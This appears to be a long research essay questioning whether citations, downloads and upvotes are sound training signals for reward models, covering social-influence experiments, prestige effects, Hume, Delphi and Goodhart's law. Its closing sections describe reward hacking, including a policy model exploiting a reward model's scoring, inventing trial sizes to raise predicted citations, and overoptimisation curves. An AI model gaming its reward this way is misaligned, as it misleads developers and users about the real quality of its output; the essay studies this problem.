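One way to find out how much of an item's success is luck would be to run history again and see whether the same items win. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did this with music. Its 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, visited a website where they could play any of 48 songs by unknown bands and then download it if they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

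Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. They listed the songs in random order the first time, and the second time they put the most downloaded songs at the top in the worlds with counts. The figures below are from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009). The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when every song has an equal share of the downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them.

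| In the worlds with download counts | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of playing the most downloaded song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a middling song | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, lowest to highest world | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

The Gini coefficient was only 0.19 among people in the second experiment who saw no counts. Seeing the counts therefore made hits bigger, and sorting by the counts made them even bigger.

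The hits also differed across the eight worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured each song's quality by its popularity among people who chose without seeing counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could have almost any level of success. Salganik and Watts later repeated the sorted version with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Inequality was about as high, but success was somewhat more predictable, perhaps because each participant played twice as many songs and so was less likely to miss a good one.

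The counts seem to have affected which songs people played more than what they thought of them. In the second experiment, people who saw counts downloaded 40% of the songs they played, and people who saw none downloaded 38%. The gap was wider in the replication (19% against 14%), but this may be partly because the counts led people to better songs.

Something similar probably happens with citations. A researcher who finds the famous paper first, reads it carefully and agrees with it has formed their own opinion, so the citation is a sincere endorsement, as assumption 1 requires. But the researcher never considered an equally good obscure paper, so the difference between the two papers' counts still depends on earlier counts.

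### Whether better items catch up

False popularity can become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the download counts partway through, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. The actual popularity of most songs then began to move toward their false rank.

Van de Rijt nevertheless argues that crowds usually correct such mistakes. If 80% of people have chosen the worse paper so far, its share will shrink unless at least 80% of newcomers choose it too. The smaller share then makes it less attractive to the people after them. In the urn, newcomers choose each paper almost exactly in proportion to its existing share, so the worse paper's share has no tendency to fall. A moderate number of people who judge for themselves is enough to change that.

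The evidence for his view is good. He reanalysed the original music markets and found that in 15 of the 16 worlds, the ranking of songs matched their quality more closely in the second half of the downloads than in the first. In the upside-down markets, the better songs were also regaining popularity. He then ran a longer experiment in which 5,068 people chose between pairs of options, such as two pieces of music or two film stars running for president. In each pair, he gave a false lead of about 93% to 7% to the option that people liked less when choosing alone. In all seven pairs, the better-liked option eventually overtook it.

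This is reassuring for a developer who uses matched pairs. Each label depends only on which item is ahead, so it remains correct if popularity exaggerates real differences but keeps the items in the right order. The exaggeration would matter to a developer who also used the size of the lead, as *VPO* does.

However, correction can take a long time. In van de Rijt's experiment, a typical false lead was about 120 votes to 8. If 60% of later participants choose the better option, it draws level only after about 560 more votes have been cast. Real early leads are usually much smaller, but so are real totals. In a pair of papers with 20 and 12 citations, the leader may still be ahead because of a lucky first year.

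Correction also requires that people come across the less popular option. In another version of the experiment, participants saw only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, which made exposure proportional to popularity. The worse option kept its lead permanently in two of the seven pairs. Van de Rijt points out that in science, too, people easily come across famous scholars' work in textbooks and lectures, and find highly cited articles more easily than obscure ones. Citations may therefore correct themselves less well than his main experiment suggests. How a site displays its items probably matters as well. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues report an experiment in which social influence did not necessarily make success unpredictable.

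### What a prize does to papers already in print

An author's name can influence readers even when a paper has few citations. Robert Merton argued that a well-known scientist gets more recognition than an unknown one for work of the same quality. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. He also noticed that prizes exaggerate small differences. The French Academy has only 40 seats, so whoever would have occupied the 41st gets none of the prestige of membership, although they may be about as good as the person in the 40th.

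Famous authors may write better papers, so comparing them with obscure authors can't isolate the effect of prestige. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, therefore looked at papers that scientists had published *before* becoming Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigators, a prestigious and well-funded position in American biomedical research. The appointment couldn't improve a paper already in print. The researchers paired 3,636 of these papers with papers by scientists who had won only early-career prizes. The two papers in each pair had appeared in the same journal in the same year and had gathered citations at nearly the same rate until the appointment.

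MIT News' *How the 'Matthew Effect' helps some scientific papers gain popularity* reports that the resulting increase in citations was 12%. This is consistent with the averages in Azoulay and colleagues' 2012 working paper, where the winners' papers gained about 40 citations each in the ten years or so after the appointment and the comparison papers gained about 36. Azoulay and colleagues call the effect small and short-lived.

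Most of the boost came from papers published in the year before the appointment. These gained 24 extra citations over ten years, while similar papers averaged 68 in total. Older papers gained little or nothing, presumably because readers had already made up their minds about them. Among the recent papers, the boost was about twice as large for those in less prestigious journals, and also larger for those on novel subjects. Papers by the less eminent winners gained about 2.9 extra citations a year, and papers by the more eminent ones only about 0.3. People seem to rely on prestige when they have little other information. This fits the survey experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, in which seeing a citation count mattered mainly for little-cited papers.

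Azoulay and colleagues doubt that people added the extra citations just to mention a famous name. If anything, the increase was proportionally larger among authors working on closely related problems, who were better placed to judge the work. So the prize may have led competent people to read a good paper they would otherwise have missed, just as the download counts led people to songs.

An effect of this size would rarely create a wrong label by itself. If two equal papers have 68 citations each and one gains the full 24 extra, the gap is 26% of the higher count, just short of the 30% that Tong and colleagues require. However, *The missing Nobels*, a review of research on scientific prizes, reports that related papers by other scientists lose citations after an HHMI appointment. If the second paper also lost four citations, the pair would meet the 30% requirement.

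These estimates may also be too low for science in general, because the scientists in both groups were already distinguished. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the same rise in status might do more for someone who started with less. They also describe a natural experiment by Simcoe and Waguespack on proposals for internet standards, in which "et al." sometimes happened to hide an author's name. Hiding a high-status name led to fewer downloads than hiding a low-status one.

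*Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients* found that Nobel laureates and MacArthur Fellows received fewer citations per paper for work published after the award than before it, with a median drop of about 4. This seems to count against the Matthew effect but doesn't refute it, because committees choose people who have just done exceptional work, and the winners' next papers are likely to be more ordinary whatever effect the prize has on citations. The youngest winners, aged 41 or under, received more citations per paper for work published after the award.

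### Reputation as evidence

One objection is that scientists mostly earn their prestige. The committee that chooses HHMI investigators consists almost entirely of members of the US National Academy of Sciences, and their opinion of a scientist is better evidence than most readers could gather themselves. Some apparent favouritism is also real quality. When Azoulay and colleagues compared papers that HHMI investigators and the comparison scientists wrote *after* the appointment, the investigators' papers had about 10 more citations each. That advantage shrank by more than a third when each pair of papers had to come from the same journal.

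Prestige can even produce the quality it seems to reward. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* cites a study of a grant competition in which applicants just above the cut-off later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below it. The winners may well have used the money to write better papers. A citation count that favoured those papers would accurately reflect their quality, even if luck had decided who won the grants.

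It is therefore reasonable for a reader to use reputation, but when many readers do so, the total of their choices becomes less informative. Suppose that each of 101 readers has a 60% chance of recognising the better of two papers, and all know which one an expert committee prefers. The committee is right 80% of the time, so a reader who disagrees with it should defer to it. If they all do, each reader is right 80% of the time instead of 60%, but the total is also right only 80% of the time. A majority of their own impressions would have been right 98% of the time. Salganik and Watts noticed the same paradox in their music markets, where popularity was useful to each listener, but the more listeners used it, the less informative the final counts became.

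Deference can make the citation count more accurate when readers are poor judges. If each reader's own impression were right only 52% of the time, a majority of 101 would be right about 66% of the time, and following the committee would be better. The case for deference is therefore strongest for difficult technical work that few people can assess. Even there, all 101 citations reflect a single judgement, the committee's. A developer could get the same information from the list of prizewinners, without mistaking it for the community's judgement.

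Prestige is also a worse problem for training than luck, because it isn't distributed randomly across papers. Leading laboratories tend to work on particular topics, with equipment that others can't afford, and their abstracts reflect this. Even without authors' names, a reward model can learn to recognise such abstracts. If they are ranked above the ones they're paired with partly because of who wrote them, the model will score those topics and methods too highly, unless the developer also controls for author and institution.

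## Whether wide approval shows what people value

Assumption 3 is that if 500 people separately and sincerely approved of an item, and luck, prestige and gaming did not affect the count, their approval would be good evidence of what matters to them.

### The case for the assumption

The argument that wide approval shows what people value starts from the claim that people's actions reveal their values. People who answer a survey may say what sounds best, whereas a scientist who keeps building on a certain kind of work has given up time for it. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Inferring values from behaviour is most convincing when the act requires sacrifice, and an upvote requires almost none. It is also less reliable when people act on impulse, as when smokers who want to quit still buy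 cigarettes.

Communities also correct individual errors, because separate mistakes mostly cancel out and people catch some of the rest by arguing with one another. But a prejudice that nearly everyone shares doesn't cancel out, and few people object to it.

Lasting approval filters out fashion. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, David Hume pointed out that Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased readers in Paris and London. He thought authority or prejudice could make a bad poet popular for a while, but that foreigners and later generations would see the faults. So approval that survives changes of government, religion and language probably owes little to any of them.

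There is good reason to trust old citations over last week's upvotes, but a citation total doesn't record how long the approval lasted. Suppose one paper gets 300 citations in three fashionable years and then none, while another gets 15 a year for twelve years, for a total of 180. After twelve years the first paper leads by 40% of the higher count, which is enough for the pair to pass the filter that Tong and colleagues use. The first paper is then labelled "preferred", even though it hasn't been cited for nine years.

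### Hume's qualified judges

Tong and colleagues cite Hume in support of treating citations as a community's verdict. They also cite Kant, who described taste as a shared sense that considers how others might judge. Hume's standard, however, was the joint verdict of only those critics who had good sense, a fine perception of detail, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He thought such people were rare in any age.

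Authors who cite papers do fairly well on sense and practice, since most have trained for years in their field. They do worse on comparison, because they may never have opened the paper that a developer pairs with the one they cited. Hume also wanted critics to be free of prejudice, which meant forgetting their interests as friends, enemies or rivals, but authors often cite friends, enemies and rivals while trying to get their own paper accepted. Voters are further from Hume's standard. He thought a critic should go through an important work more than once, but the Reddit users whom researchers tracked for a year mostly voted on posts they hadn't opened.

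Hume believed that many people who would not notice a beauty by themselves can enjoy it once someone points it out, and that each convert wins over others. Mass approval could then follow good judgement after a delay. A count produced this way would violate assumption 2 but would still be evidence of quality.

Hume made this argument about poetry and oratory, which weakens it as a case for training on citations. He thought the theories of philosophers and theologians were far more exposed to "the revolutions of chance and fashion", and that a civilised nation could easily admire the wrong philosopher. One can reply that his examples were Aristotle and Descartes, and that experiments now test physics in a way that nothing tested scholastic philosophy. That seems right, but then the experiments are the main reason to trust physicists, and Hume's argument adds little.

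Hume did not think that lasting admiration settled moral questions. He praised the lasting appeal of Homer's poems but still counted the inhumanity of some of their characters as a real defect. He also suspected that some apparent moral agreement comes from language. Everyone praises "charity" because the word implies praise, but people disagree once they describe what a charitable person would do. A comment that praises fairness in general terms could therefore get upvotes from people who want opposite things.

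(Scholars read the essay in conflicting ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, many discussions also misrepresent Hume by concentrating on this one late work.)

### What experts choose and what authors cite

A citation is rarely a moral judgement. Physicists who cite a measurement of neutron decay may think it important and accurate, but they express no view about honesty or kindness. The best reply is that citations might at least show the values scientists hold *as scientists*, such as rigour and a sense of which questions deserve years of work.

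*Citations versus expert opinions* (Smolinsky, Sage and colleagues, 2020) compared citations with expert judgment in mathematics. Mathematicians prove their results, so they seldom cite a paper to refute it, and hostile citations can't explain much of any mismatch between citations and expert judgment. Between 1995 and 2006, the reviewing journal *Mathematical Reviews* gave "Featured Reviews" to work that its editors and outside experts considered especially important. The experts chose articles when they were new, before citations could influence the choice.

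Smolinsky and colleagues could match 734 featured articles to a citation database. Of these, 122 (17%) were also among the 1,559 most cited, roughly the top 1% of the field. They report a correlation of at most 0.11 and conclude that expert judgments and citation counts are "largely independent".

I think that conclusion overstates the gap, or at least the arithmetic does not support it. If the two selections were unrelated, about 7 articles would appear in both, but 122 did. A featured article was about 17 times as likely as an average one to be highly cited. The pattern is similar in biology. Of the papers that biologists recommended through a service called F1000, 11.7% were in the most-cited 1%, about twelve times the rate expected by chance. Citations clearly carry information about which papers experts admire, but most of those papers are not among the most cited.

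Some of the mismatch is probably the experts' fault. Studies of peer review mostly find agreement between reviewers below 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no measure can agree closely with judges who disagree with one another. (Reviewers may agree more about outstanding work, but Smolinsky and colleagues found no research on this.)

They also suggest that a paper that solves an old problem may end a line of research, leaving few later authors with a reason to cite it. A reward model trained on citations could then learn to score papers that open problems above papers that solve them, even in a field whose members admire both.

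The experts' choices also matched other signs of what mathematicians care about. Across twelve subfields, the number of featured articles had a correlation of 0.91 with hiring by leading departments and 0.89 with the declared interests of American Mathematical Society members. The number of highly cited articles had weaker correlations with both, at 0.80 and 0.67. Twelve subfields is a small sample, though, and larger subfields tend to have more articles, more hires and more interested members. The society has since ended Featured Reviews, and when one of the researchers asked for the list of featured articles, it offered a list of highly cited articles instead.

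### What people react to and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing assumption 3 directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. One set held the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, chosen by predicting engagement such as replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet. The other held the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

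Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So people's behaviour differed from their stated preferences, mainly on political tweets.

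This is only indirect evidence about upvotes and likes. The algorithm predicted one person's reactions, including passive ones, while a like count is the total of many people's deliberate clicks. A like may be closer to what someone wants than a two-minute pause over an infuriating tweet. The users were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Asking people what they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, and the new top ten were less angry and less partisan. But the improvement came almost entirely from dropping tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets less hostile to the other side, hostility fell sharply without making the selection more one-sided.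 However, that tie-breaking rule adds a value that didn't come from the users' answers.

### Majorities, division and intensity

A majority can be wrong. Large majorities have approved of slavery and of persecuting religious minorities, and an accurate count of their opinions would have recorded that approval. This doesn't contradict assumption 3, which concerns what people value, whether good or bad. But that scope makes the assumption less useful, because a developer who wants a model to behave well also needs an argument that the crowd's values are good.

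Condorcet's theorem can't establish that wide approval shows what people value, because it assumes that each person is right more often than wrong. On factual questions, someone can sometimes check whether people are right. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them, and a vote would have gone against both, but when the barrel is emptied there is an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. Moral disputes usually can't be checked this way.

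A total also hides division. Suppose 600 of 1,000 readers approve of one view and the other 400 find it hateful, while 550 approve of a second view and nobody minds it. On a site with likes but no dislikes, the first view wins. Whether it *should* win is debatable, but a developer who has only the totals can't even ask the question. (Some systems instead reward agreement between groups that usually disagree.)

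Approval counts also leave out how strongly people feel. In the example below, 1,000 people read two posts. Many mildly like the first, and a few care deeply about the second.

| | Mildly liked view | Deeply held view |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supporters | 400 | 150 |
| Strength of each supporter's feeling, from 0 to 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Supporters multiplied by strength | 400 | 1,350 |
| Upvotes if every supporter votes | 400 | 150 |
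| Upvotes if 20% of mild and 60% of devoted supporters vote | 80 | 90 |

If most people mildly prefer one view and a minority cares far more about another, the majority's view wins easily when everyone votes. One might defend this result because there is no agreed unit for comparing how strongly different people feel, and counting each person's vote equally at least stops fanatics from getting extra votes.

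But the last row undermines that defence. People who feel more strongly are presumably more likely to click, as with shares of posts that make people angry, so intensity still affects the count by an unknown amount. A real total reflects both how many people agree and how much they care, and 90 upvotes could come from 90 mild supporters or from a devoted minority.

### Who gets counted

The people who click or cite are often not the people a view affects. Patients with the muscle disease in Greenberg's study had the most at stake in the β amyloid claim, but only authors could cite it. Leaving patients out seems fine when the question is whether the protein is present, which they are in no special position to answer, but it is harder to defend for a question such as which symptoms researchers should try to relieve first.

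Votes raise the same problem more often, because people vote on how others should live. Tenants on one forum and landlords on another would sincerely upvote different views about eviction. A developer can reweight a survey if its respondents are disproportionately young or male, but can't do the same for anonymous votes without knowing who cast them.

### Moral verdicts from a forum

The objection that citations aren't moral judgements doesn't apply to "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask who was in the wrong. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 626,714 verdicts on 32,766 anecdotes from the forum. They counted verdicts written in comments, not upvotes, and used only direct replies to the original post to make the judgements more independent.

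In one anecdote, the writer shut the door on a salesman who had not yet spoken. All seven people who judged it blamed the salesman. Seven verdicts is a small sample, but half of the anecdotes had eight or fewer.

Many cases split readers, so Lourie and colleagues trained models to predict the whole distribution of verdicts, not just the most common one. I think this was the right choice, because we learn very different things about a community's values from a 55–45 split than from a unanimous verdict. They also warned that one community's norms may be inappropriate in another.

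The following year, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a model that gave a moral verdict on almost any situation a user typed in. Many of its training situations came from Reddit, including this forum, but paid crowdworkers supplied the 1.7 million judgements. On new examples, Delphi matched the workers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the period.

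The public sent Delphi over four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it, and the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also answered that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, but that spending $15 billion was wasteful.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues objected that some of Delphi's training judgements weren't moral ones. Drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", for example, but not immoral. Their main complaint was that Delphi's makers said it described people's ethics, when its answers were prescriptions. Someone who asks whether an act is wrong and reads "it's wrong" has received moral advice, whatever the designers intended. This seems correct to me, although "most of our American respondents would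 call this wrong" would have been an honest answer from the same data.

Jiang and colleagues conceded in the later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), that the crowdworkers were mostly educated, white Americans and that Delphi called it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where people consider it unclean. They also tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right. Delphi rejected 1.3% of all the statements, but 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people.

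When the researchers changed the wording from what people *have* a right to do to what they *should* have a right to do, the overall failure rate dropped to 0.2%. The model had apparently learned something about both what rights people should have and how the world treats poor people, and the wording affected which one its answers reflected.

The remedy Delphi's developers proposed comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 suggested finding moral principles by studying many people's judgements of particular cases. He later argued that ethics must "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can overrule popular judgements and popular judgements can overrule principles. Adding training examples about social justice cut Delphi's failures from 1.3% to 0.7%. This helps, but the developers had to decide which popular judgements needed correcting, and they couldn't do that by counting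 how many people agreed with each one.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. They criticised the field for concentrating on whether models agree with humans about carefully chosen scenarios. A model could pass such a test by reproducing mistakes that many people make.

### Unpopular views as errors

People change their values partly by listening to someone who disagrees with nearly everyone. Talat and colleagues argue that averaging existing opinions can't replace this process. The forum post *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* similarly warns that a model trained on social feedback may come to treat "most people think so" as the meaning of "true". The post's author wants to be able to reason with a model from the premise that eating meat is wrong, even if 90% of people think it's fine.

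Training can exaggerate a modest majority. Suppose that view A beats view B in 60% of comparisons, so that a Bradley-Terry reward model gives them strengths $p_A$ and $p_B$ in the ratio 3 to 2. The policy that maximises reward minus the drift penalty then has

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the last factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that started out equally likely to express either view would end up expressing A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of people preferred B. A larger $\beta$ would reduce this shift, and real training may stop well short of it. However, nothing in the procedure distinguishes a minority view from an error such as a spelling mistake.

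A commenter on the forum post replies that people agree about far more than they argue about. The commenter says nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be very bad and fairness is desirable, and that a model that learned only these things would already be much safer than one that hadn't. The post's author largely agrees, but adds that these are still particular values that exclude others. I think the commenter's point is the best practical defence of assumption 3, but it only works for values that almost everybody shares, and a developer needs millions of votes least for those.

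On contested questions, a model's majority verdict could also change what people think. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, gave 2,159 people dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole" and asked for a verdict before and after showing some of them how the forum had split, but no arguments. Among people who saw only the split, 15.9% of judgements weakened, compared with 5.3% in a control group. A judgement weakened if the person changed the verdict or became less confident. Among those who learned they were in the minority, the figure was 27.3%.

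The experiment can't show whether the revised judgements were better or how long they lasted. But if a popular model answered its users with the majority view, some people in the minority would probably move towards it, and their later votes would make the majority look larger.

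## What happens when a model is trained to raise an imperfect measure

Assumption 4 is that a policy model gets higher predicted counts by producing more of what people value. A count could satisfy the first three assumptions reasonably well and still fail this one, because training reinforces anything that raises the predicted count, whereas most authors and voters weren't trying to maximise the counts they produced.

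This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Neither version specifies how much pressure on the measure is too much, or whether the goal it stands for gets worse or just stops improving.

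### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people often group under that name. Each involves a goal and a proxy, a measure someone uses because they can't observe the goal directly.

Regressional Goodhart affects every inexact measure. If the proxy is the goal plus some noise, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise. The most cited papers of 2015 are probably both better and luckier than average, so anyone judging them by their citation counts would overestimate their quality.

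In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops tracking it at extreme values. Suppose 200-word comments get more upvotes than 20-word comments because they explain more. A reward model that learns from these votes that longer comments are better may give its highest scores to 5,000-word comments, although no voter in the data saw one that long.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Medical papers that report large trials may attract more citations because large trials provide better evidence. A model trained to raise citations could learn to mention ten thousand patients in its abstracts even when no trial of that size took place.

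Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different goals, such as an author who buys citations. A capable policy model could also be that party if it inferred how the reward model scores text and generated text to exploit the scoring.

### A worked example

Suppose that the score an item receives is

$$S = V + B,$$

where $V$ is endorsement and $B$ is everything else that raises the count, such as convenience, amusement, prestige and luck. Let both be normally distributed around zero and independent of each other, with a variance of 1 for $V$ and 3 for $B$. The variance of $S$ is then 4, its standard deviation is 2, and its correlation with $V$ is 0.5. Nobody has measured the real proportions, but 0.5 is not an unfair figure for citations, given their low to moderate correlation with quality.

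The score looks useful when a developer tests it on pairs. For two random items, the chance that the one with the higher score also has more endorsement is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.5)}{\pi} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Now let the developer generate 100 items and keep the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner has an $S$ of about 5.0. With independent normal variables, the expected share of this that comes from $V$ is the share of the variance that comes from $V$:

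$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(B)} = \frac{1}{1+3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

The winner therefore has about 1.25 of endorsement and 3.75 of everything else. Three quarters of the gain is not endorsement. Selecting harder doesn't change the proportions:

| Items to choose from | Average $S$ of the winner | From $V$ | From $B$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
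| 10,000 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

A developer who could select on endorsement directly would get 2.5 from 100 items, so selecting on the score wastes half of the possible gain. The selected item still has more endorsement than an average item about 92% of the time.

The example is also too pessimistic in one respect. A reward model takes only the text as input, so it can't learn the part of $B$ that came from a lucky first vote. If two of the three units of variance came from such luck, and the model learned everything else perfectly, endorsement would make up half of the gain instead of a quarter. The rest of $B$ would be predictable from features of the text, which a policy model can learn to produce.

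### How endorsement can fall

In the example, endorsement never falls, however hard the developer selects. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for training with a drift penalty. If the error in the score is independent of the true value and extreme errors are rare enough, weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit. So the case against assumption 4 depends on whether these conditions hold.

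Independence is the easier assumption to doubt, because some features raise $B$ and harm $V$. Suppose a policy model can add exaggeration to the winner of the 100, which has an $S$ of 5 and a $V$ of 1.25. Each unit of exaggeration adds 2 to $B$ and subtracts 1 from $V$, so $S$ rises by 1. After two units, $S$ is 7 and $V$ is −0.75, which is worse than an item picked at random. If reviewers had kept exaggeration out of nearly all the papers in the data, it would barely have affected the original correlation, and the developer's tests would not have revealed the problem.

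A model trained to raise an imperfect measure can learn to earn reward in ways its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. The model doesn't have to intend it either. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If a policy model trained on its scores apologises by chance even a few times, training reinforces the habit.

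Training a model to raise an imperfect reward can make its outputs worse even if the reward is wrong only about a rare output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which a model produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it correlates with acceptability in ordinary use, but a spurious feature gives the rare output the highest reward. Strong optimisation moves the model towards the rare output, and average acceptability falls from 0.74 towards 0.4.

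The other condition is that extreme errors are rare. Suppose that one post in a thousand goes viral for reasons unrelated to endorsement and gains 100 to 1,000 points. The highest-scoring of 10,000 posts would almost always be the one that went most viral, and its average endorsement would be close to zero, compared with 1.9 in the table above. Kwa and colleagues proved that with errors like these, called heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no better than before training, even under a drift penalty.

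In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) mention citation counts as a proxy for being a good scientist. For one kind of heavy-tailed error, they estimate that selecting on a proxy with a 0.9 correlation with the true goal can become counterproductive when the selection is stricter than the top half. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it has shown them. The proxy underestimated this effect but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Out of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the true goal, while the highest score on that goal was 56,539.

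Using raw citation counts directly as a reward would be risky because they are heavy-tailed, with a few papers collecting very many citations. Matched pairs offer some protection because they record only which paper has more citations, not how many more. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They still expect independence to fail in practice, which matched pairs don't prevent.

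### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can raise a proxy measure before causing overoptimisation, where the goal behind the proxy stops improving or gets worse. Detecting this takes many human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans and treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

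The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. When the policy generated many answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and falls to zero when $d$ reaches 5. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the bracket. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

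Regressional Goodhart with normal noise can't explain the fall, as the worked example shows. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the policy had moved to kinds of answer that were absent from the proxy's training data. Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. The drift penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warn that the curves might not hold for models capable of it.

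Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It also found that correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school maths problems rose and then fell as a reward model chose from more answers.

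*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to satisfy checklists graded by a weaker AI judge, and had both that judge and a stronger one grade the models' answers to new questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The answers had become more like templates. A judge that was too generous would have shifted the scores by a constant amount, so generosity alone can't explain why one judge's scores rose while the other's fell.

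A fall is common but not inevitable. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain conditions, selecting more strictly can produce any of four outcomes: steady improvement, improvement then decline, decline then improvement, or immediate decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that a proxy that overrates everything by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The size of the error therefore matters less than whether the proxy overrates the outputs that optimisation favours.

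Two recent results weaken the practical case for counts. The first concerns their main attraction, which is that there are so many of them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the *logarithm* of the number of comparisons. On this formula, collecting ten times as many pairs as Tong and colleagues' 720,341 would raise it by only about 8%. (More encouragingly, the pattern survived when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.)

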